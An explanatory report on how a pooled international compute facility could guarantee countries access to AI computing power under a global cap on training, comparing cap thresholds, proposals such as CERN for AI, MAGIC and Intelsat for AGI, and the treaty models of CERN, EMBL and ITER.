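# Pooled international compute facilities as a guarantee of access under a global cap on AI training

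## Why would a global cap on AI training call for a shared computing facility?

A pooled international compute facility is AI computing hardware, on one or more sites, that several states pay for and govern together and that governments and researchers from all of them may use. Most countries own few of the chips that train advanced AI systems, and sharing is one way for them to get access to more. A shared facility would have a more specific purpose if governments agreed to a global cap, an international upper limit on the computing power used for AI. The cap would bind every country that signed it, including the many that are nowhere near the limit. Guaranteed access to the facility could be part of what those countries get in return for signing.

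### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the processing power that trains or runs AI systems, and the specialised chips that supply it. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of text or other data while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. The same chips can do both, so an inspector cannot tell just by counting the chips in a building whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers.

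The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for halting very large training runs worldwide, distinguishes this total from FLOP per second, the speed of a chip or of a cluster of linked chips. A slow cluster can finish a large run if it has enough time. These large totals are written as powers of ten, where 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

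A stock of chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves half of its chips' rated speed, which is a reasonable working assumption, 1,000 H100s need about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Three kinds of cap

A per-run limit caps the FLOP that any single training run may use, but not the number of chips a country owns or the number of smaller runs it carries out. An aggregate cap limits the total compute that a state, or the world, may own or use in a period, and negotiators would have to divide it into national quotas. A limit on cluster size restricts how much hardware may be housed in one place, or requires a licence or inspectors for clusters above a certain size.

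*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that four specify thresholds. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would allow runs a thousand times larger.

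| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
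| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The thresholds come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the H100 figures are calculated from them at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues needs some caution, because their paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite and that triggers closer scrutiny when crossed, which is milder than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group probably intended the stricter reading.

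Limits on the size of computing clusters back up limits on training runs. Scher and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the level of training compute at which monitoring starts and about four years to reach the level at which training is banned. A cluster at Miotti's size limit would need about six years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and a cluster at Aguirre's limit would need between seven and eight months.

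The case for a shared facility is strongest under an aggregate cap, but that cap is the least developed of the three. Al Ramiah and colleagues list limits on chip production and quotas on compute use among the rules a regime could set, but the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten contains no figure for any country's quota.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low limit. DeepSeek-R1, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B already exceed it, at about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. Better algorithms also let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a limit meant to hold capabilities in place would have to fall over time.

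### Who has the compute now

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million chips, apparently also in H100-equivalents, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

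The division by country is less certain. According to Epoch AI, about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance was in the United States in May 2025 and 15% was in China, which left about a tenth for everyone else. That count is old for this field, since the world's stock has grown about sixfold since then if growth has continued at 3.3 times a year. Other measures give China a smaller share. The ownership data behind the 20.2 million total attribute 1.12 million to China, or 5–6%, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the Chinese share at around 11% by measuring the same database in electrical power. If China's chips draw more electricity per operation, that would explain much of the difference. Chinese laboratories also rent compute abroad, which ownership data don't include.

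The rest of the world has a small share of compute by any measure. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15% of global compute, Europe 5%, and all other countries outside the United States 11%. The last figure includes planned sites in Australia, Malaysia and Japan. Training compute for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, is even more concentrated. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total.

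However, an organization can use compute without owning it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. A university in Nairobi or Lima can in principle do the same on a smaller scale, at the market price. A country without chips can therefore still get compute, at least as long as there is capacity for sale.

### What a cap would freeze

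If governments capped the world's total compute close to today's level and gave each state a quota equal to its current holdings, the present shares would become permanent. When the stock of compute grows to 3.3 times its size in a year, about 70% of the compute at the end of the year is new. A country that owns none today can still bid for part of that 70% if it has money and electricity. Under the cap, the only new chips would be replacements for worn-out ones, and these would go to states that already had a quota.

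The rental market would tighten as well. Cloud companies now expand to meet demand, but under a fixed total they could serve a foreign customer only by turning away someone else, possibly a domestic firm with government connections. An aggregate cap would therefore close both routes by which a country without chips can now hope to get compute. It is hard to see what could replace them except some form of reserved share.

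A per-run limit does much less of this. It doesn't cap the number of chips, and by forbidding the largest runs it might even free some capacity for rent, though probably not much, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that most AI compute does not go to the frontier laboratories. A low limit would also make the largest permitted run affordable on a modest budget. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a pool of 1,000 H100s could complete that run in about 23 days. If it were 10²⁷ FLOP, finishing in the same time would take a million H100s, more chips than either Miotti or Aguirre would allow in one cluster.

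Scher and colleagues want the world to keep its current, safe AI applications, so firms that had trained models above the per-run limit before it took effect could presumably keep selling access to them, while nobody else could train an equivalent at that scale. Under their limit on cluster size, a university with three ordinary servers of eight H100s each, 24 in total, would need a monitored site to put them in. For a small country, a facility shared with its neighbours might be the cheapest way to have such a site.

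### Restraint in exchange for access

A government that holds few chips has reasons to refuse such an agreement. It would give up the chance to catch up, under rules that others had written. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, for example, begins with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China. But a country that could not afford the banned training runs anyway would lose little this year. States with the capital and power supply to build large clusters within a few years would give up the most.

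Whether a country's refusal to join the cap would matter to others depends on how small a dangerous computing cluster can be. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years.

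Koopmanschap and Barten provide a second reason for a shared facility, though they do not draw that conclusion themselves. Satellites can fairly reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, but a site that size could still complete a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban, in less than a month. To find such a site, inspectors would want electricity records and permission to fly over the territory, and even these may not be enough. Only the country's own government can grant them, so even a country with no chips has cooperation to offer.

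This suggests a bargain in which states accept restraint and cooperate in exchange for guaranteed access. It resembles the treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons, under which states without such weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues mention the access side of the bargain when they write that the coalition could encourage participation with benefits such as "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They also hold economic sanctions in reserve, and they expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress the remaining developers. If they are right, the two powers could offer access voluntarily and later withdraw it. The case for a bargain is stronger if hidden clusters are as hard to find as Koopmanschap and Barten believe, because the search would then need willing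 help from a country's electricity companies, and sanctions are a poor way to get it.

A guarantee of access could cover chips, computing time on a shared machine, or the use of a finished model. A state that received chips would keep them on its own soil and use them as it saw fit within the cap, but it would need a power supply, engineers and a monitored building. With computing time, the recipient would need less, because its researchers would send their jobs to a site elsewhere, but they would depend on whoever controls that site. A health ministry with no AI researchers could benefit from a finished model straight away, but it would learn little about how to build such systems and would have to accept the terms set by the model's owner. A per-run limit on training would not restrict model use, since inference is not training, but under an aggregate cap on chips, model use would compete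 with all other uses of those chips.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No global cap on AI compute is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. The two governments that matter most, the US and China, have started to talk. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that another round would take place by November. Before leaving for Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a channel for reporting serious incidents, but he did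 not list a limit on compute among its aims (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that neither their content nor a date for negotiations is public. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and later said in Washington that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If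 he carries that out, countries without chips will find it harder to get compute even without a cap.

Some AI companies and members of Congress are pressing for slower AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, called for slower capability gains. His position falls short of a global cap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes principles for American legislation, including speed limits to guard against AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He would also let the government halt a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported on 30 November. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI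 argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development outright.

The United States could pass legislation of this kind without any other country's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it could slow its own laboratories, for instance by limiting their compute, without an agreement with China and probably without losing its lead. The article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. If the United States acted alone, it would not need to persuade other countries to join a treaty, and so would not have that reason to pay for their access to compute.

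## Who has proposed a shared facility, and what did they propose?

Researchers and think tanks have published several designs for AI facilities that a group of states would own together. Some are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. The designs differ mainly in purpose. Some would give public researchers computing power on a scale that only large companies have today, and others would help countries with little compute of their own. The most ambitious would train frontier models in a single international project. Some of these, but none of the other designs, include a ban on large training runs elsewhere.

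### Public research capacity in Europe

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, train its own large models, and develop applications and hardware. Its founding members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would decide strategy and leave daily decisions to the managers. Sensitive work would take place at a central site. Other research programmes and several computing hubs would be spread across the member countries, so that more of them received some of the money.

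The Centre for Future Generations puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It estimates that €400 million would buy and connect some 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so €25 billion would cover roughly 310,000 at the same price. It also notes that AI chips last about four years on average. If nearly all of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them as they wore out would cost about €6 billion a year. The founding payment alone would guarantee computing time only until the first chips wore out, so the think tank asks members for long-term commitments.

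A country's access would depend on its class of membership. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both classes might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Universities and companies from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules.

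The institution would at first publish its models' parameters for anyone to download. Once models became too dangerous to publish, for instance because they could help someone design a pathogen, it would release them only to licensed firms, and it would keep the riskiest models on its machines. Non-member countries would therefore benefit most in the early years, while the models were still safe enough to publish.

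The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which advises the European Commission, proposed a narrower scheme in 2024. Its European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) would give academics in Europe computing power, cloud services, data and training so they could use AI in their research, Science|Business reported at the time. The institute would have no single site. The advisers didn't give a cost, and their chair, Nicole Grobert, said this was for the Commission to decide.

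Both plans are about European science and competitiveness, and neither depends on a global cap. They are relevant to such a cap because they show how governments respond to requests to fund a shared facility.

### How the European plan shrank

Holger Hoos, a professor of AI in Aachen and a founder of the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, had campaigned for a "CERN for AI" for years. The confederation and euRobotics had asked for €100 billion over six years, or about €17 billion a year. The later plan from the Centre for Future Generations comes to €10–12 billion a year. Hoos welcomed the advisers' interest but told Science|Business that EDIRAS was too narrow, since engineering, manufacturing and public administration need AI as much as science does. He wanted one central facility with supercomputers used only for AI, and warned that a distributed institute could "far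 too easily" turn into a new label for existing schemes.

The advisers and their supporters had practical reasons for spreading the institute out. Grobert said that it would involve every part of Europe, and that a single building made little sense when so many people work from home. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, argued that expanding what already exists would be cheaper and better. His centre coordinates the group behind LUMI, one of the existing supercomputers, so he had an interest in the outcome. A Commission source gave what was probably the decisive reason: EU governments would find it hard to agree on one location for something as sensitive as AI. A facility with members on several continents would face the same difficulty.

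In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told an AI summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission then announced a series of supercomputers in different parts of Europe, called AI Gigafactories, and a programme called AI for Science. In an opinion piece for Science|Business, Hoos and his colleague Morten Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" and describe AI for Science as largely a bundle of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

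Hoos and Irgens point out that CERN is based on a treaty that secures its funding for decades. It takes only public money and is independent of industry, of any single government and of the Commission. Each member country sends a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body, and its researchers work in one place before taking what they have learned back home. Hoos and Irgens see no sign of this model in any of the Commission's initiatives.

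Both men lead the organisation whose own plan was not adopted, and the gigafactories are at least new hardware rather than the relabelling Hoos had feared. But they are right about the main difference, which is that a call for proposals ends when its budget is spent and gives participating countries no lasting right to anything.

The campaigners also disagree with one another. The Centre for Future Generations would accept private money, which Hoos and Irgens would not. It also rejects a treaty organisation, because one would take years to set up, and prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. If the aim is to catch up with American companies, the Centre's preference for speed makes sense. A facility that backed a global cap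 would need permanence more, because its members would have given up training rights in return for access to it. Negotiating the cap would take years anyway, so a quick legal form would save little time.

In 2024 a Commission source said the most plausible path was to pilot EDIRAS under Horizon Europe and expand it from 2028. On that timetable, 2026 would be a pilot year at best. Hoos and Irgens are now calling on a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found a treaty-based centre themselves.

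### Facilities for countries with little compute

Taylor and Tan (2025), in *AI Multilateralism*, propose that a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest organisations jointly build, own and govern AI infrastructure, including compute, data, models, tests and finished applications. Their 36-month plan would start with pilots in green energy trade, the valuation of nature and the monitoring of biological threats. They cite a recent prototype that worked across borders as evidence that the proposal is feasible.

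As part-owners, members would be in a stronger position than customers, who can lose a service if the supplier changes its mind. But most middle powers could already pay for some compute. The proposal's abstract includes no budget, and no share for anyone outside the coalition.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a design closer to development aid. Its Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom the market serves badly, funded by member states and international development programmes. It would work with leading AI companies to obtain suitable technology, and with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what they needed. It could also set fair prices for the use of models, and pay for the training and infrastructure people need to make good use of them.

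Ho and colleagues give a reason for this that is unrelated to poverty. AI companies often restrict how deeply outsiders can work with their models, for fear that competitors will copy them, and this can rule out socially valuable uses that a company has no interest in developing. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a legitimate international route to powerful AI could reduce instability between competing states.

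The Collaborative would mostly provide models and support in using them, which would suit countries with few AI engineers. As with other aid, though, the supply would depend on what donors were willing to pay each year.

### One joint project at the frontier

A joint frontier project would pool the money and talent for the largest training runs. Its supporters hope that having fewer competitors would reduce the pressure on developers to cut corners on safety. The important question for countries that don't run the project is what they would get out of it.

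Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the most sweeping proposal, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to stop anyone else's larger runs, and would control chip exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The facility would be in a neutral, secure place such as Singapore, although Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. The paper gives no budget and sets aside whether the ban is politically feasible.

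Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join MAGIC and want broad participation in the ban. Only a few members would take part in the research, and the scientists would undergo background checks. The other members would receive results. The first would probably be scientific discoveries made with specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Sharing these discoveries with one more country costs almost nothing. If the consortium later built general-purpose systems that it considered safe, members would divide the economic gains.

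Hausenloy and colleagues mention a shared facility only in a footnote, where they write that "in some versions" MAGIC could run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that outsiders would use remotely while staff monitored what they did with it. They don't say how large it would be or who could use it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership led by the United States. Its members would be Canada, Australia, allied democracies in Europe and East Asia, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and received levels of access based on what they paid. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services.

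He estimates that by 2030 a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. That is probably more H100-equivalents than exist today. Few allies could build a tenth of such a cluster alone, so allies would have good reason to pay for a share of a joint one.

Belfield suggests two ways for the partners to use the resulting model. They could send requests to it through an API, with the model staying on its owner's machines, or the partnership could deliver the model's parameters to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. He compares the second option to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations while inspectors watch for diversion. China and other adversaries would not be members of the partnership.

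His partnership would buy the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and others would get them a generation later. It would not ban anyone else's training runs, but it would still limit what companies and countries outside it could train, without any treaty.

A related proposal in the same paper, the Secure Chips Agreement, is closer to a bargain between states. Its members would agree not to use advanced chips for excessively risky training runs, and only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI would be allowed to import such chips.

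Belfield says in a footnote that people in the Global South have a moral claim to share in AI's benefits because they bear some of its risk, but he observes that many international agreements look more like deals. He leaves open what these countries could offer in return. One possibility is help in finding hidden computing clusters.

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed the most concrete offer to outsiders. His *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) contains a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. He calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

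The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Other governments, including China's, and very large companies could buy shares, but the United States would hold a majority. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. MacAskill sets no total budget, but expects a single leading training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue.

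Members would need the organisation's approval for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Non-members would count as "in good standing" if they verifiably made no such runs without permission and did not attack members. In return, they would receive part of the profits, the right to buy access to some of the project's models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. The project would cut all other non-members out of trade in AI.

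MacAskill reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing. They would divide half of this equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 50 million people would own about 0.06% of the project. That stake could be worth a lot of money if AGI were as valuable as he expects, but it would not entitle the country to any computing time.

His overview describes non-members' access to the models as cheap, while the draft treaty mentions only that they could buy it. The treaty also lists the ability to buy frontier chips as a benefit for members, so a country that kept to the limit without joining might be unable to build a modern cluster of its own.

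| Proposal | Members | Site | Budget | Who gets access | Limit on other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Central site and several computing hubs | €30–35 billion over three years | Members according to class; the public while models are safe to release | None |
| EDIRAS | An EU institute | Spread across Europe | No figure | Academics in Europe | None |
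| MAGIC | Any state that signs | One neutral site, such as Singapore | No figure | Members share results; remote computing in some versions | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| US-led partnership | United States, allies and companies | United States | Hundreds of billions of dollars for a 2030 cluster | Partners, through an API or licensed copies | No ban, but first claim on new chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders and later buyers of shares | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | No total | Members; non-members in good standing may buy some model access | Approval needed above 10²⁷ FLOP |

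MAGIC and the Intelsat plan both use per-run limits. None of the five designs divides an aggregate cap into national quotas and sets part of it aside for a common pool.

### What the cap proposals say about access

The proposals for a cap mostly concern limits and inspections. Scher and colleagues offer access to infrastructure as a reason to join, but do not specify what infrastructure or how much.

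MIRI, the organisation behind that proposal, has also published a *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement, which goes through all fifteen articles and describes several permissions. States could keep using AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and a technical body could authorise special training runs for safety or medical purposes. These permissions are valuable to countries that have chips, but the summary describes no article that would give chips or computing time to a country without them. The summary leaves out a lot of detail, so the full draft may contain some smaller promise, but it would be odd to omit a guarantee of access, which would be a central term of the agreement.

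MIRI's proposed procedures would also make such a promise hard to enforce. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP. The American-Chinese Executive Council, which decides unanimously, may arbitrate disputes, so a country that believed the two powers had denied it promised computing time would have to complain to those same powers. Leaving the agreement would not help it much either, because it would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

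*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives the full wording of a treaty that would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require regulation of those above 10²¹. States would have to report where they keep large concentrations of chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits. One article would commit each state "to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to ensure that the benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally".

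That clause specifies no quantity, no deadline and no body responsible for delivery. A country that had received nothing would struggle to prove a breach as long as the richer states kept attending meetings about benefit-sharing. If it tried, the treaty would direct it to negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice. Another article describes an international agency that would enforce the treaty and research powerful AI, but it would oblige states only to negotiate the agency's creation.

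Negotiators could also attract signatories without building a shared facility. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that certifies whether countries meet international standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If the United States and China both took part, the threat of exclusion might bring in most other states at little cost to the two powers, who would then have much less reason to pay for a shared facility. Countries would join to keep their existing access, which is limited for many of them.

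### What a guarantee would have to specify

A government can rely on a promise of access only if the text specifies how much it will receive, who may claim it, and what happens if the facility does not deliver. None of the proposals described here specifies all three for compute or model use.

The Intelsat plan comes nearest to guaranteeing access. It identifies the countries that qualify and gives a formula for their shares in the project. However, it sets no minimum for model access, and the organisation itself would decide whether a non-member was still in good standing. Under Belfield's proposal, allies could object, and could leave if their objections had no effect. That is a real remedy for a country like the Netherlands, which makes machines the project cannot do without, but it would do little for a country with nothing to withdraw. The Centre for Future Generations says more about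 how the institution should discipline members that misbehave, up to expulsion, than about what members could do if the institution failed them.

Access also often means permission to buy, as it does in the Secure Chips Agreement and MacAskill's draft treaty. That permission matters if the alternative is an embargo, but it wouldn't help a university that can't afford commercial prices today.

A firmer promise need not be expensive, at least under a low limit. A treaty could, for example, give each of 150 states enough free computing time for its public universities and agencies to carry out one training run of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow. At half the chips' rated speed, each state would need about 560,000 hours on a single H100. A pool of roughly 10,000 H100s in constant use could supply all 150 states. That is less than 0.1% of the world's present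 stock, and at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, the chips would cost about $300 million, excluding buildings, power and staff.

Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, fulfilling the same clause would take nearly ten million H100s, more than half of the world's AI compute. Negotiators who chose this higher limit would have to promise each country far less than a maximum-size run.

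## What can be learned from CERN, EMBL and ITER?

A treaty that promised every member computing time would need an institution able to deliver it for decades. Governments have run shared scientific machines for that long, and campaigners for a shared computing facility usually cite CERN as the success to copy. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), based in Heidelberg, adapted CERN's treaty to a field that relies on many smaller instruments. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France, is many years late. Its members include the United States, China and Russia.

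### Why European governments built CERN together

After the Second World War many of Europe's best physicists left for the United States. Hoos and Irgens recount that no European country alone could match the American or Soviet laboratories, so twelve pooled their resources. CERN describes its founding aims as restoring European science, countering the brain drain and fostering peaceful collaboration.

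Seifert writes in an informal history of CERN's founding that American officials hoped a large European laboratory without nuclear reactors would bring West Germany back into European science and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If he is right, CERN was an early example of offering countries a shared facility in place of a dangerous national one. But Seifert calls his history a patchwork of inferences. CERN's members also did not promise to give up anything in return, and France, a member, tested a nuclear weapon in 1960.

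Setting CERN up took almost five years. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the main documents, starting with a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. An interim agreement followed in February 1952. The final treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), took effect in September 1954. According to Seifert, the founders considered sites in Denmark, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland and soon settled on Geneva.

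The CERN Convention could take effect only after seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as the host, and those states had to account for at least 75% of the contributions. A computing facility could use a similar rule to avoid opening without enough money or its host's consent.

### What CERN's members pay and what they get

Each member of CERN pays a share of the budget in line with its average net national income over three years. CERN's Council, on which all members sit, revises the shares every three years. The Council can limit what any one country pays and reduce the share of a country with low income per person. States that join later also pay something towards existing machines.

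This formula would suit a computing facility with both rich and poor members. Replacing worn-out chips under the Centre for Future Generations' plan would cost about €6 billion a year. A country with 0.05% of the members' combined income would pay €3 million of that.

The Convention is much less specific about access. CERN must make its results generally available and may not work for the military. It can train researchers and arrange exchanges of scientists. But no article entitles a member to a fixed amount of accelerator time, in proportion to its payments or otherwise. Outside scientists work at CERN by invitation and under the authority of its Director-General.

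Physicists can manage without such a guarantee because many of them want the same data. According to Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped to design and build CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Thousands of people can study the record of the same particle collisions without using it up, but an hour of computing time given to one user is unavailable to everyone else. A computing facility would have to decide how much each member gets, and CERN's treaty contains no formula for this.

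CERN's Convention offers a remedy for broken promises. If the CERN Council cannot settle a dispute about the Convention, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice, unless the countries involved agree on another route. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country with a similar complaint might have to take it to the United States and China. A clause like CERN's would give small countries a better chance of getting what they were promised, provided the treaty stated an amount of computing time that a court could enforce.

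Countries outside CERN have no right to use its machines, and they can join only if every member agrees. Cooperation with outside institutions needs the support of only two thirds of the members. Anyone can read the published results.

### EMBL's smaller and more scattered model

In 1973, governments signed the agreement to create EMBL, and Europhysics News (1973) reported that they had modelled it on CERN's Convention. The ten founders were nine European countries and Israel. EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), a reprint of the treaty, directs the laboratory to concentrate on work "not normally or easily carried out in national institutions". Members pay according to national income, as at CERN. The Council can reduce a country's contribution if it would otherwise exceed 30% of the total.

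The founders committed themselves for seven years. They expected start-up costs of about $11 million at 1972 prices and running costs rising to about $4 million a year. Germany provided the site in Heidelberg and gave a further 12 million marks, which reduced what the others had to pay.

EMBL resembles a computing facility more closely than CERN does, because it does not depend on one enormous machine. The first plans included outstations at existing physics laboratories in Hamburg and Grenoble, and the Council can add others by a two-thirds majority. A computing facility could likewise install chips at national computing centres that already have engineers and a power supply, which would also avoid putting everything in one country.

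The agreement requires EMBL to provide visiting scientists with working space and research facilities, and to provide advanced training. This is closer to a guarantee of access than anything in CERN's Convention, but it sets no number of places and reserves none for poorer countries. Formal cooperation with a non-member state requires a unanimous vote. A computing treaty could keep the duty to host and train visitors and add a minimum number of places for each region. For a country with few AI engineers, the training might be as useful as the computing time.

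It would be hard to set up a pooled compute facility as cheaply as EMBL. Even adjusted for fifty years of inflation, EMBL's starting costs would be less than 1% of the €25 billion that the Centre for Future Generations wants for data centres. Finance ministers would examine a request of that size much more closely than one the size of EMBL's.

### How ITER's members divided the work

ITER is supposed to produce ten times as much heat from fusion as its operators put into the fuel. Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States designed the reactor together under the International Atomic Energy Agency. Talks on building it began in 2001, but by December 2003 they were deadlocked over whether to put it at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan.

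The deadlock lasted until June 2005. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) sets out what Japan received for giving way. Europe and Japan would each contribute €339 million to joint fusion research in Japan. Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. It also let Japanese suppliers make some of the parts Europe had agreed to provide, worth about 10% of the construction cost. Members of a computing facility could avoid much of this bargaining by dividing the chips between two sites, although the largest training runs would still need many closely linked chips.

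Europe pays five elevenths of ITER's construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay one eleventh each, so India pays as much as the United States. *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Kramer, 2016) cites a draft ITER estimate of €18–22 billion for the project up to its first operation, which would make a one-eleventh share €1.6–2 billion. Equal shares on this scale would exclude most of the countries that a computing guarantee is meant to help.

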